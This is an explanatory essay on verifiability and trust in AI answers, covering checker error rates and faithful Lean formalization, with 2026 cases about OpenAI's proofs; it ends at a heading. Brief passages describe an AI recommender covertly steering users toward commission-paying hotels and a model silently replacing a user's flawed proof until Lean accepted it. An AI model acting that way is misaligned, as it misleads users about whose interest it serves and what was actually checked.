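# What It Means for an AI's Answer to Be Verifiable, and When to Rely on It

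## Correct, verifiable and trustworthy answers

An answer from an artificial intelligence (AI) system is verifiable to the extent that someone other than the system can determine whether it is correct. This matters when people act on an AI's answer, such as a mathematician given a proof, a programmer given code, a patient asking about a drug, or a loan officer reading a credit score. Many of these answers now come from large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and reply in ordinary prose. Their wrong answers often read as smoothly as their right ones, so how well an answer reads is a poor guide to whether anyone should act on it.

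People may accept an answer because it is right, because they could check it, or because it comes from a source with a good record. Everyday words such as "reliable" do not distinguish between these reasons, but a person who has established one may know very little about the others.

### How the three properties come apart

An answer is correct if it meets the requirements of the question, whether or not anyone can tell. It is verifiable if, assuming it is correct, a specified checker could establish this with specified evidence, time and skill. The checker accepts or rejects the answer, and may be a person, a program or another AI model. Trustworthiness is a property of the answer's source. A person, instrument or system is trustworthy in a domain if there are good grounds for relying on its answers there. Relying on an answer means acting on it as if it were correct.

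An answer can be correct even if nobody can verify it and its source is not trustworthy. Suppose someone tosses a coin and, based on the result, asserts that an even number of people stood on London Bridge at noon on 3 March 1850. The assertion has about a 50% chance of being right. But if nobody counted at the time, nobody can check it now, and the coin toss gives no reason to trust the speaker.

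An answer can be wrong but still verifiable. If an AI says that 17 × 24 = 418, anyone who can multiply will get 408 within a minute or so. The answer is verifiable in the sense that matters to the person who receives it, because the procedure that would have confirmed a right answer shows that this one is wrong.

Before launch, the makers of a weather balloon's thermometer compared it with a reference instrument and found it accurate to a fraction of a degree. Ten kilometres up, it transmits a reading of −52 °C. Nobody can check that reading, because the balloon carried no second thermometer and the air has since moved on, but the comparison before launch still gives good grounds for using it. Occasionally, ice on the sensor throws a reading off by several degrees, and a trustworthy source then produces an answer that is neither correct nor verifiable.

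A model can be reliable in some domain even when its overall accuracy is poor. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that sorts cases into two classes and gets half of them right, no better than chance. Suppose an analysis shows that the model's errors cluster. A credit-scoring model, for example, might be right more often about some groups of applicants than about others. A loan officer who knows the pattern can rely on the model for the applicants it handles well and ignore it for the rest, even though its overall accuracy is still 50%. A single accuracy figure is therefore not enough to decide when to rely on a system.

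### What "verifiable" leaves open

Definitions of "verifiable" are often incomplete. UC Irvine's *Verifiability*, a lecture slide on software engineering, calls software verifiable if one can "easily" determine whether it has the desired properties, but doesn't say who should find this easy or what they have to work with. The statement "this answer is verifiable" is incomplete unless it specifies the claim, the checker, the evidence supplied with the answer, and the resources the checker may use.

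The claim comes first because every check compares something with something else. SEBoK's *System Verification*, part of a reference work for systems engineers, makes this explicit: an engineer verifies an element against a specific reference, such as a requirement. The precise statement of what an answer must satisfy is its specification. In formal verification, where one proves by mathematical logic that a system behaves as required, the notation forces the claim into the open. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes it as

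M ⊨ P

which means that the system M satisfies the property P. M might be a program whose parts run at the same time, and P the property that they never end up waiting for one another forever. The attempt ends, when it succeeds, in a proof that covers every case or in a counterexample, an input on which the program fails. Engineers often have to add the environment E in which the system runs, which gives E, M ⊨ P. For a model that learned from data, Wing proposes adding D, a description of the data that the model has met and will meet: D, M ⊨ P. Each extra letter is a condition on the guarantee. If someone proves that an image classifier withstands small distortions of the pictures described by D, a user who feeds it a different sort of picture has no proof of anything. Wing adds that some properties people want from AI, transparency among them, have no formal statement yet and may never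 get one. For those, no proof of this kind is on offer.

Whether an answer is verifiable can depend on who or what is checking it. A computer can check every step of a formal proof that runs to millions of lines, but no mathematician has the time to. If an AI system drafts a letter of condolence, the sender can tell on one reading whether it expresses what they wanted to say to the family. A program can't check this because it doesn't have the sender's intention to compare the letter with.

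What human checkers can verify also depends on their expertise. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill gives the example of medical consent forms. Doctors give patients long, complex documents about a procedure, and patients sign them without understanding them. The documents contain all the evidence, and a specialist could use it, but the patient, who has to make the decision, cannot.

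Evidence matters because it can turn a laborious check into a trivial one. For example, someone checking that 8,051 is not prime by testing the primes in order, starting from 2, finds a divisor only on the twenty-third attempt. If the answer includes the factorization 83 × 97 = 8,051, one multiplication is enough. Computer scientists call such extra material a certificate.

Of the things that determine whether an answer is verifiable, people most often forget to name the checker's resources, such as time. If an AI-written report has 200 citations and each takes a reader three minutes to look up, checking them all takes ten hours. An editor with one free afternoon could verify any single citation but not the whole report, however scrupulously the system has listed its sources.

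### Verified, and explained

An answer is verifiable if someone could check it, and verified once someone or something has checked it and it has passed. The label "verified" needs to come with details of what the check covered and who or what carried it out. Without them, it could mean that a specialist spent a week on the answer or that a program confirmed that the web links open.

*What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page from the joint AI committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42), collects the relevant definitions from published standards. They define verification as confirmation, through objective evidence, that something fulfils specified requirements, with a note that this assures only conformity to the specification. Validation is confirmation that the thing suits its intended use, so an answer can pass verification but fail validation.

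People may give more reliable answers when those answers can be checked, even if nobody checks them. O'Neill points out that audits work partly through incentives, because managers who know that an auditor may qualify the accounts have a reason to keep them accurate. Whether the possibility of a check improves an AI system's answers depends on how its developers trained it, and the person reading an answer usually has no way to know. Verifiability alone therefore usually gives that reader no extra reason to trust an unchecked answer.

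The same standards define explainability separately, as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that humans can understand. According to their note, it is meant to answer the question "Why?" without arguing that the course taken was the best one. An answer can therefore come with an explanation and still be wrong. Someone who arrives at 418 for 17 × 24 might explain that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 78, and that the two add up to 418. This explanation shows how the error came about, and it is useful because the reader can check each step and find that 17 × 4 is 68. An explanation with steps the reader cannot check adds understanding, or the feeling of it, but does not show whether the answer is correct. An answer can also be correct without an explanation, as when a pocket calculator gives 408.

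### Trust and reliance

A person who cannot or does not want to check an answer has to decide whether to depend on its source. Philosophers distinguish two ways of doing so, trust and mere reliance. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier describes trust as reliance on another's good will. Mere reliance can rest on habit, fear or self-interest. Baier gives the example of shoppers who learn that somebody has deliberately poisoned food in the local shop. They go on relying on the shop after they have stopped trusting it, because they may have nowhere else to buy food and can count on the new security guards to frighten the poisoner off and on the shopkeeper's concern for profits. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, would have been disappointed if he had slept in one morning, but someone whose trust fails is, in Baier's phrase, "betrayed, or at least let down".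 According to *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, later philosophers mostly forgot the words "or at least let down" and came to treat every breach of trust as a betrayal.

Good will is a demanding condition for trust, since people seem to trust strangers without assuming much of it. Katherine Hawley proposed commitment instead. On her account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, trusting people to do something means believing they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. In her example, a man comes to count on his partner to cook dinner every night. Because the partner never committed to doing so, he has no cause to feel betrayed by an evening without dinner. One counterexample to this account, from Andrew Kirton, is an enlisted sailor struggling in the water after his ship sank, who trusted the rescuers to ignore their duty to pick up the officers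 first and felt betrayed when they followed it.

It is at least unclear whether a language model has good will towards anyone, or commitments, but relying on it requires neither. Reliance doesn't require certainty either. For Richard Holton, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia also reports, to rely on something happening is only to plan on its happening, which a person can do while having doubts. This fits the decision about whether to act on an AI's answer well. A cook may act on a conversion from ounces to grams that is 95% likely to be right, but a nurse measuring a dose should not, even though both have the same opinion of the source.

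Jacovi and colleagues hold that mere reliance fits AI badly, because people do attribute intentions to it. In *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability*, Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2023) argue that users of systems that make their own decisions need to know whether those decisions are for their benefit, as well as whether the system is reliable. They mention real systems that polluted more than the law allowed without their users being able to see it. The same concern applies to answers, whatever one thinks about machine intentions. A system that recommends hotels may be accurate about every price and still steer its users towards hotels that pay a commission. "Good grounds for relying on its answers" must therefore include grounds for thinking that the system is answering the user's question rather than a similar one that suits its operator.

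O'Neill objects to the aim of simply increasing trust, since trust is valuable to those who give it only if they place it well. Investors trusted Bernard Madoff with billions, and he defrauded them. In a 2007 British poll, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists, but these figures measure respondents' attitudes, not how truthful either group is. Similarly, the number of people who use a chatbot doesn't show whether its answers can be trusted. O'Neill argues that people need evidence about honesty, competence, reliability and motivation in the particular matter, in a form they can assess.

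Jacovi and colleagues propose a way to test whether trust in an AI system is well placed. The test requires a contract, an explicit statement of what the system can be counted on to do, such as "classifies these scans correctly" or "does not discriminate by race". A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. A user's trust is warranted if it is caused by the system's trustworthiness, which means it would fall if the system became worse at its task and nothing else changed. Suppose a user trusts a diagnostic tool because its interface looks good. Good interfaces and good models often go together, since well-funded teams tend to produce both. But if someone secretly replaced the model with a poor one and kept the interface, this user would still trust the tool. The user's trust was therefore unwarranted even before the swap, when the tool was excellent.

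The authors suggest an experiment: measure users' trust, make the model better or worse, then measure their trust again. They take the size of the change in trust as the amount of trust that is warranted. They acknowledge that there is little research on the question. One study they cite found that an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. Most ordinary confidence in AI answers would probably do badly on this demanding test, at least where it depends on how polished the writing is. Checks are valuable partly because they make trust respond to the model's errors. For example, a user who works out a multiplication by hand stops believing the calculator when it gives a wrong answer.

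### Does trustworthiness require verifiability?

Unlike the definitions so far, those from the standards bodies make verifiability part of trustworthiness. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary for information technology, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". According to a note, verifiability includes measurability and demonstrability by objective evidence. The committee's terminology for AI, which ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 reproduces, has nearly the same wording.

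Under this definition, a system that is always right is not trustworthy if nobody can establish that it is. This puts the burden of proof on the supplier, which is presumably the point. A buyer cannot act on reliability they have no way to detect. O'Neill observes that untrustworthy people have to hide their untrustworthiness to succeed, so the absence of visible faults is weak evidence of trustworthiness.

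The harder question is whether the system's general performance or each of its answers has to be verifiable. If general performance is enough, the balloon thermometer qualifies, since its makers measured its accuracy against a reference. If each answer has to be verifiable, neither the thermometer nor most witnesses qualify. The ISO/IEC vocabulary is compatible with both readings, because it applies trustworthiness to products and services and also to "data and information", which would seem to include a single temperature reading.

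Jacovi and colleagues in effect reject the link between trustworthiness and verifiability. For them, a system is trustworthy if it is able to keep its contract, whether or not anyone can find that out. O'Neill similarly describes the doctors with the incomprehensible consent forms as "in all likelihood trustworthy", although their patients cannot tell from the paperwork. Under the ISO/IEC definition, with the patient as the stakeholder, those doctors are not trustworthy. That seems the wrong conclusion about the doctors, though it is a fair criticism of their forms. Mousavi and colleagues take a position in between, treating verification as an important input to trustworthiness but not as part of its meaning.

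Trustworthiness, defined earlier as good grounds for relying on a source, still depends partly on verification. Somebody must have evidence about the source, such as a long record of accurate answers, but nobody needs to be able to check every answer. A trustworthy source will therefore sometimes be wrong in a case where no one can notice. A person who finds that risk too high for a given decision has a reason to insist on answers that can be verified individually.

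### What a passed check is worth

A checker can accept a wrong answer or reject a right one, and these errors have different consequences. A checker is sound if it never accepts a wrong answer, and complete if it never rejects a right answer that comes with proper evidence. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Outside mathematics, both are usually matters of degree and can be expressed as two error rates.

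Suppose that an AI system answers 1,000 questions and gets 950 of them right. A checker passes 98% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. It therefore passes 931 of the right answers and 5 of the 50 wrong ones. Of the 936 answers that pass, 931 are right, or about 99.5%. The general formula, a case of Bayes' theorem, is

P(right, given a pass) = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of answers that are right before the check, c is the share of right answers that the checker passes, and f is the share of wrong answers that it passes.

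On harder questions, of which the system gets only half right, the checker passes 490 right answers and 50 wrong ones, so a passed answer has about a 90.7% probability of being right. Roughly one passed answer in eleven is now wrong, up from one in 187, even though the checker has not changed.

| Right before the check | Right answers passed, per 1,000 | Wrong answers passed, per 1,000 | Share of passed answers that are right | Share of rejected answers that are right |
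|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 931 | 5 | 99.5% | 29.7% |
| 50% | 490 | 50 | 90.7% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 98 | 90 | 52.1% | 0.2% |

The arithmetic is simpler in odds. A pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by c/f, here 98/10 or 9.8, whatever the starting odds. Odds of 19 to 1 become about 186 to 1, and even odds become 9.8 to 1. So a user who knows only that a checker is "98% accurate on correct answers" cannot work out how likely a passing answer is to be right. The user also needs f and at least a rough idea of how often the system is right on questions of that kind. The system tends to be right least often on hard questions, where people most want a check.

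The share of passed answers that are right depends more on f, the rate at which the checker passes wrong answers, than on the rate at which it rejects right ones. With half the system's answers right, a checker that passed every right answer instead of 98% of them would raise that share only from 90.7% to 90.9%. Cutting f from 10% to 1% would raise it to 99.0%. If f were zero, a pass would guarantee that an answer was right, even from a system that was nearly always wrong, which is why mathematicians can accept a proof from a source they have no reason to trust. The last column of the table shows the effect of rejecting right answers. When the system is right 95% of the time, nearly three in ten of the answers the checker rejects are right.

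All of this assumes one attempt per question. Suppose instead that the system cannot solve a problem, and its operator lets it keep submitting wrong answers until one passes. If each has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A user who sees only the accepted answer needs to know how many were submitted before it.

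## Making sure the checked claim is the one that was asked

A checker that makes no errors can still mislead, because it compares the answer with a specification, which may not describe what the person wanted. Suppose a programmer asks an AI system for a program that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies only that no number in the output may be smaller than the one before it. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification, and so does one that always returns 1, 2, 3. Someone could prove that either program meets the specification, even though neither sorts the list. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times, probably because it seemed too obvious to write down.

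The first step of any check is to write down what the answer must satisfy. *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) divides this into a description of what the task should do and a description of how to tell whether an output does it. For "solve x³ − x = 0" the two coincide, since anyone can put 0, 1 or −1 back into the equation. Requests in ordinary language often leave both vague. In one example, a user wants to know how long it takes to drive from Venice, California, to Paris, Texas, but leaves out most of these details, and the chatbot gives the flight time from Venice, Italy, to Paris, France. A fact-checker who looked up that flight would have confirmed the answer. *Specifications* suggests that the system either ask which cities the user means or state its assumptions along with its answer. The user can read those assumptions in a few seconds and see which question the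 system answered.

In mathematics, the specification is the statement of the theorem. For a computer to check a proof, someone has to translate that statement into a formal language. The translation is faithful if it means the same thing as the original question.

### A false version of Fermat's Last Theorem

Lean is a proof assistant, software in which people or AI systems write proofs so that a computer can check every step. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, sets out four questions to ask before believing a theorem on the strength of such a check. The first is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. Buzzard's example is an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2:

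∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n

In words, the statement is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ differs from cⁿ. This is false, although it looks right. Lean's natural numbers, written ℕ, include 0, and if a, b and c are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0. Lean still compiles the statement because it is well-formed. Adding the conditions a > 0, b > 0 and c > 0 fixes it.

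This mistake is unlikely to do much harm, since Lean will reject every attempted proof of a false statement. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. Suppose the writer remembers to exclude 0 but states that the equation has no solutions for *some* exponent of at least 3, instead of for every one. Fermat proved the case n = 4 in the seventeenth century, and Lean would accept his argument as a proof of this weaker statement. The file could still carry the name "FermatsLastTheorem", because Lean does not check whether a name matches what was proved.

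A proof that passes is some evidence that the statement is faithful, because it rules out every mistake that would make the statement false. Buzzard relies on this for the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of it in 2026. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional items on the list. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. His reasoning is sound for some mistakes but not others. If the code defined one of those groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and nobody could prove that the list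 was complete. But a definition that was too broad would only make the theorem easier to prove, so the proof would not reveal the mistake.

A mathematician who knows Lean can usually tell by reading whether a short formal statement matches the original claim. Longer statements are harder to check. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, that rests on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, Lean's expert-checked mathematics library. Faults also turn up in collections of Lean problems that researchers use routinely. 梦晨 (2026) reports in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, that an audit of five such collections produced 4,833 findings. They included false statements and "empty" theorems, which hold only because nothing meets their conditions. The number of findings suggests that such faults are common,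 though the article does not give the number of statements audited, which would be needed to calculate an error rate.

### Could a machine check the statement too?

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that no formal derivation can show that a formal object matches something outside the formal system. He was writing about computer programs, in a debate that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had opened in 1979. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) summarises his argument as follows. A derivation establishes relations between formal objects, and the behaviour of a physical machine is not a formal object, so a proof about a program cannot establish what the machine running it will do. Kallel and El Louadi apply the same argument to mathematics, where a proof cannot establish that a formal statement matches the meaning of the question. Mathematicians pass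 that meaning on through papers, seminars, examples and usage, and no official formal text contains it.

Kallel and El Louadi derive a regress from this. Let Q be the informal question and S the formal statement. A computer can check that S means the same as Q only if Q is also formal, so someone must first write a formal version of Q, S′. The computer can then compare S with S′, but someone must still establish that S′ means the same as Q. This is the original problem, and a third version, S″, would raise it again. They conclude that the regress can end only when a human judges, unaided, that some formal object expresses an informal meaning, and that no machine can make this judgment, even in principle.

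The regress shows that the judgement is not a proof, but it doesn't show that only a human can make it. That conclusion assumes that a mechanical check needs both sides in formal form, which is true of proof checkers but not of language models. A model can judge whether a question in English matches a statement in Lean without anyone writing S′. Its verdict is fallible and proves nothing, but the same is true of a mathematician's, so if the regress disqualified one it would disqualify the other. The remaining question is empirical, namely how often each accepts an unfaithful statement and how often each rejects a faithful one.

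Kallel and El Louadi have a partial answer to this. Researchers score translation systems against pairs of informal and formal statements that humans have matched, and a good score cannot guarantee a match for a question that nobody has paired yet. But comparing the balloon thermometer with a reference instrument didn't guarantee any single reading either, and it still gave good grounds for using the readings. The objection does leave mathematicians with a special role as the reference instrument, since what a question means depends on how they use it. It also suggests that a model's verdict deserves the least trust on new definitions at the edge of a field, where there are few human judgements to compare it with.

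Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) make another argument for pessimism in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. A faithful translation has to resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose, and they argue that this is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop. No program can solve the halting problem in every case. But such results only rule out a method that always works. Programmers often prove that a particular program stops, and a translator may likewise get a particular theorem right.

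Machines can also provide indirect evidence that a translation is faithful without interpreting its meaning. If two people translate Q independently, Lean can check a proof that their versions are equivalent. Both people might have made the same mistake, so the regress remains, but this check would expose many careless slips. For example, someone trying to prove Buzzard's false Fermat statement equivalent to the correct one would get stuck at 0.

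### What was left to read in OpenAI's ten proofs

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published results, each with a Lean proof, on ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, most of which had been open for decades. The proofs had no gaps and used only the three standard axioms of Lean's library, and OpenAI supplied the settings for rechecking them with a second, independent program. It also put the statements of the results in separate files, so that a reader could examine what had been proved without reading the proofs.

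Kallel and El Louadi measured 20.6 MB of proofs and 55.6 KB of statements, a ratio of 379 to 1. The statement of the most disputed result is 223 lines long, which they call an afternoon's work for the right reader. This should encourage anyone who thinks machine-made proofs are too long for people to read.

The definitions are the harder part. The twelve statement files import all of Mathlib but mostly define the important notions afresh, with 218 local definitions for 38 theorem statements. The file on spherical codes has 60, while the file on one result in group theory has 3. Many people have used and examined the shared library's definitions, so mistakes have had time to surface. Local definitions haven't had that scrutiny, so the reader has to compare each one with the standard meaning of the term. For the most disputed result, this takes a specialist in the field who reads Lean fluently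 and is willing to spend days on another organisation's claim. Kallel and El Louadi therefore recommend using library definitions wherever they exist, even if the files become longer.

OpenAI's metadata lists the release as "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents reviewed it. Kallel and El Louadi take this as a record that no human expert checked the statements, though they concede that it does not prove that none read them. They contrast the release with an OpenAI result from May 2026, a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On the day OpenAI announced the counterexample, five mathematicians published a shortened version that they had checked themselves, and the result entered the literature within weeks.

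Kallel and El Louadi attribute the difference between the two outcomes to the lack of human readers. Two cases are little to go on, and these differ in other ways. The May proof was about a question on points in the plane that a schoolchild can understand, so few people would doubt that it addressed the right question. The other nine August results carried the same "agent-reviewed" label, and the two report no dispute over those. Their more general point is stronger. A person who reads a proof line by line has to understand what it is about, and so also checks the statement. If a computer checks the proof instead, nobody checks the statement unless someone sets out to do so.

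### How statements go wrong

Kallel and El Louadi list six kinds of mismatch for a reader to look for. The table adds Buzzard's Fermat example as a seventh.

| Kind of mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| "For every" and "there is" stand in the wrong order | In the proof of the Kepler conjecture, a constant may differ from one packing to the next, where the intended statement has one constant for all |
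| The formal statement is a convenient substitute for the original | The same project proved a bound for balls in a finite container instead of a limit over all of space |
| The file defines standard notions itself | OpenAI's statement on spherical codes has 60 local definitions |
| The statement covers fewer cases than intended | OpenAI's statement on the Connes conjecture tests one property only on spaces of a limited kind |
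| The proof establishes a condition for an object that may not be the intended one | The critic of OpenAI's Connes result alleged this |
| The statement depends on a home-made model of computation | OpenAI's result on the closest vector problem defines its own Turing machines and its own version of the complexity class NP |
| The statement covers more cases than intended | Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem includes 0 |

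The first example comes from Flyspeck, a project led by Thomas Hales and among the most careful formalizations of its time. The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Hales bounded the density inside a sphere of radius r by π/√18 + c/r, where c may depend on the arrangement. For each arrangement, c/r goes to zero as r grows, so the 74% limit follows. But a reader can calculate how large r must be to bring the bound within, say, 0.1% of the limit for every arrangement only if the same c works for all of them. The two versions differ only in whether "there is a c" comes before or after "for every arrangement".

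Some of these mismatches are deliberate. Hales openly stated that he had substituted a finite container, and the usual statement follows from his version, but somebody has to check that it does. The closest vector problem asks which point of a regular grid in many dimensions lies nearest to a given point, and some encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers depend on this problem being hard. A proof that it is hard is only as meaningful as the file's definition of "hard", so Kallel and El Louadi advise having someone review the specification for such a claim before anyone relies on the certificate.

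### The dispute over the Connes conjecture

The fourth of OpenAI's ten results refuted a conjecture about groups. A group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that one can combine and undo. Every group has an associated algebra, called its group von Neumann algebra, and different groups sometimes have the same algebra. In the early 1980s Alain Connes conjectured that this never happens to a group that meets two conditions. The group must be ICC, which means that it is infinite and every element g except the identity has infinitely many conjugates hgh⁻¹. It must also have Kazhdan's property (T). Roughly, this means that whenever the group acts on a Hilbert space (a version of ordinary space that may have infinitely many dimensions) and almost fixes some vector, it fixes some nonzero vector exactly.

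OpenAI's system constructed different groups that meet both conditions and have the same algebra. J. L. Nielsen published a critique a day later. 梦晨 reported that Nielsen had traced the 37,000 lines of code and claimed that one of the groups was not ICC and did not have property (T). Nielsen offered three possible reasons Lean had accepted the proof anyway: the code might not define property (T) faithfully, the proof might cover only part of the group, or the group in the code might differ from the one in OpenAI's written explanation. Nielsen had not independently verified whether a second group in the construction was ICC, and conceded that the code might prove that it was.

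Of these three explanations, only an unfaithful definition would leave the conjecture unrefuted. According to Kallel and El Louadi, the formal statement includes the ICC condition explicitly and defines it in the standard way. If the other definitions are faithful too, any groups with the required properties refute the conjecture, whether or not the group in the code matches the written explanation. A proof that covered only part of the group would not have passed, unless Lean's own checking was at fault. A specialist could look for an unfaithful definition in the 223 lines of the statement. Kallel and El Louadi say that reading the statement alone cannot settle the matter, but it seems to be enough to tell whether the conjecture has been refuted.

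Lean sorts its objects into levels, called universes, and the file's definition of property (T) tests only Hilbert spaces at the same level as the group. Testing fewer spaces could make the property easier to satisfy, but the restriction looks harmless for countable groups, the only ones the conjecture concerns. If a countable group almost fixes a vector, that vector and its images under the group span a space small enough to have a copy at the lowest level, so any failure of property (T) would appear there too.

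In the public argument, by contrast, a mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and other commentators found an apparent error in its group theory. People then investigated the critique itself. Its text appeared to be machine-generated, and its stated institution appeared to exist only as a website. Some participants asked language models which side was right. By late August, Kallel and El Louadi could find no qualified specialist who had publicly read the statement and explained what it meant. On 13 September, theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mathstodon, was still sharing the critique's abstract, which ends by declaring the conjecture open.

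The conjecture is false. Other people have refuted it without using OpenAI's code. Zhou (2026) constructed a different pair of groups in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, with help from an OpenAI model. Zhou had Lean check selected parts of the argument and thanks several mathematicians by name for reading or commenting on the paper. Anthropic's website has another written proof, *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, which uses a third pair. Parts of it are easy to follow. For example, one of its groups includes the operations that send each point x of four-dimensional space to v − x, where v has whole-number coordinates. Conjugating such an operation by a shift of m, where m is a whole-number vector, changes v to v + 2m. Since there are infinitely many choices of m, each of these operations has infinitely many conjugates,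 as ICC requires.

Neither paper audits OpenAI's formal statement, but both make it much less likely that OpenAI's result depends on a quirk in a definition. Zhou also describes OpenAI's groups as ICC groups with property (T), and explains that the two groups in the basic pair differ because only one contains elements of order four, which are operations that return to the start only after four repetitions. Weisstein's entry *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* in MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia, records the conjecture as disproved and credits OpenAI. The critique was therefore wrong about the conjecture and very probably wrong about OpenAI's groups. No named specialist seems to have published a review of the 223 lines yet.

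### Papers that claim more than their code

A Lean statement can also be faithful to a theorem other than the paper's main one. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, and Buzzard discusses the 290 results among them that come with Lean code. In around 38 of these, or about 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, in full generality. But the headline theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, which Xena calls an impressive achievement in itself.

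OpenAI described the code only as accompanying the papers and never claimed that it covered the main theorems. Buzzard has the impression that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete. Still, a reader who sees "with Lean code" beside a title will probably assume that Lean has checked the title's claim. For about one paper in eight, that reader would be relying on an unchecked argument. Buzzard has no particular reason to expect the remaining papers to fail, but notes that nobody has yet done the comparison systematically for many of them.

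OpenAI posted six papers dated 4 December 2026 on four-dimensional spaces that have the overall shape of a sphere but a different smooth structure, so calculus works differently on them. One such space is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that one exists. The papers also claim that there are infinitely many. "Checked in Lean" is accurate only for the claim that one exists, so a reader who needs there to be infinitely many has to examine the written argument.

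### The Navier–Stokes proof and its translation

Even if the Lean code proves the paper's main theorem, it may use a different argument from the paper's. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point. Quanta Magazine wrote that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, and Scientific American wrote that it "all but guarantees its correctness". Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but deny that it shows the long written proof OpenAI published with it to be correct.

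In one example, a user wanted to prove that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The user gave ChatGPT a wrong proof and asked for a Lean version. The proof factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, while p(0) is 1. ChatGPT returned a Lean proof that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. The theorem was true and the Lean proof was valid, but the user's own proof was still wrong. An AI system that keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it can repair or replace the original argument along the way, and Lean's acceptance does not show whether it did.

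Two passages of the Navier–Stokes paper differ from the closest Lean code. The first is a lemma that takes a function F and finds the function whose derivative in a certain direction is F. To control m derivatives of the result, the written lemma needs m + 4 derivatives of F. The Lean version needs m + 5, so it is weaker. The second passage bounds a term that involves the fluid's pressure. The paper's bound depends on one measure of how far two solutions differ, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies, and its proof uses a substantially different argument.

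Neither difference shows that the paper is wrong, and the authors say they make no claim about its correctness. The first lemma looks right as written. Its proof breaks F into waves, each with a frequency k. Taking m derivatives multiplies a wave's size by up to about |k|ᵐ, and reversing the derivative can multiply it by about |k| once more. Control over m + 4 derivatives of F limits each wave's original size to about 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. The waves in the result are therefore no larger than about 1/|k|³, and in two dimensions these sizes add up to a finite total. The Lean proof is slightly more wasteful but still good enough for the final theorem.

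How much the mismatch matters depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone who only asks whether the equations can blow up needs the final Lean statement to be faithful, and can ignore differences between the written lemmas and the code. But anyone using the written lemma with m + 4 derivatives in another proof cannot cite the Lean check for it. OpenAI describes the code as containing formalizations of "the results presented in" the paper, which a reader could take to include the lemmas. Neither OpenAI nor the Lean community seems to have replied publicly to the criticism.

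The comparison also gives some evidence that machines can judge whether formal code means the same as informal mathematics. The authors asked ChatGPT whether the Lean code matched each of the two passages. It identified the differences in a little over three minutes each time, and human experts accepted its answers after checking them. The authors describe checking such examples by hand as delicate and very time-consuming. Two successes don't establish an error rate, though, and a model that finds real mismatches may also report false ones or miss others.

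## Answers that come with a certificate

Once a claim expresses what the person meant, someone still has to check that the answer meets it. A certificate can make this quick, no matter who supplied it. For example, the factors 83 and 97 certify that 8,051 is composite (not prime). The checker can be much less capable than the source, because multiplying two factors takes far less skill and time than finding them.

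Pratt (1975), in *Every Prime Has a Succinct Certificate*, describes how Frank Cole showed a 1903 meeting of the American Mathematical Society that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite, which contradicted an old conjecture of Mersenne's. Cole had spent "three years of Sundays" finding the factors, but he convinced the audience in a few minutes, without speaking, by writing out the arithmetic to show that 2⁶⁷ − 1 equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

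### A certificate for a prime number

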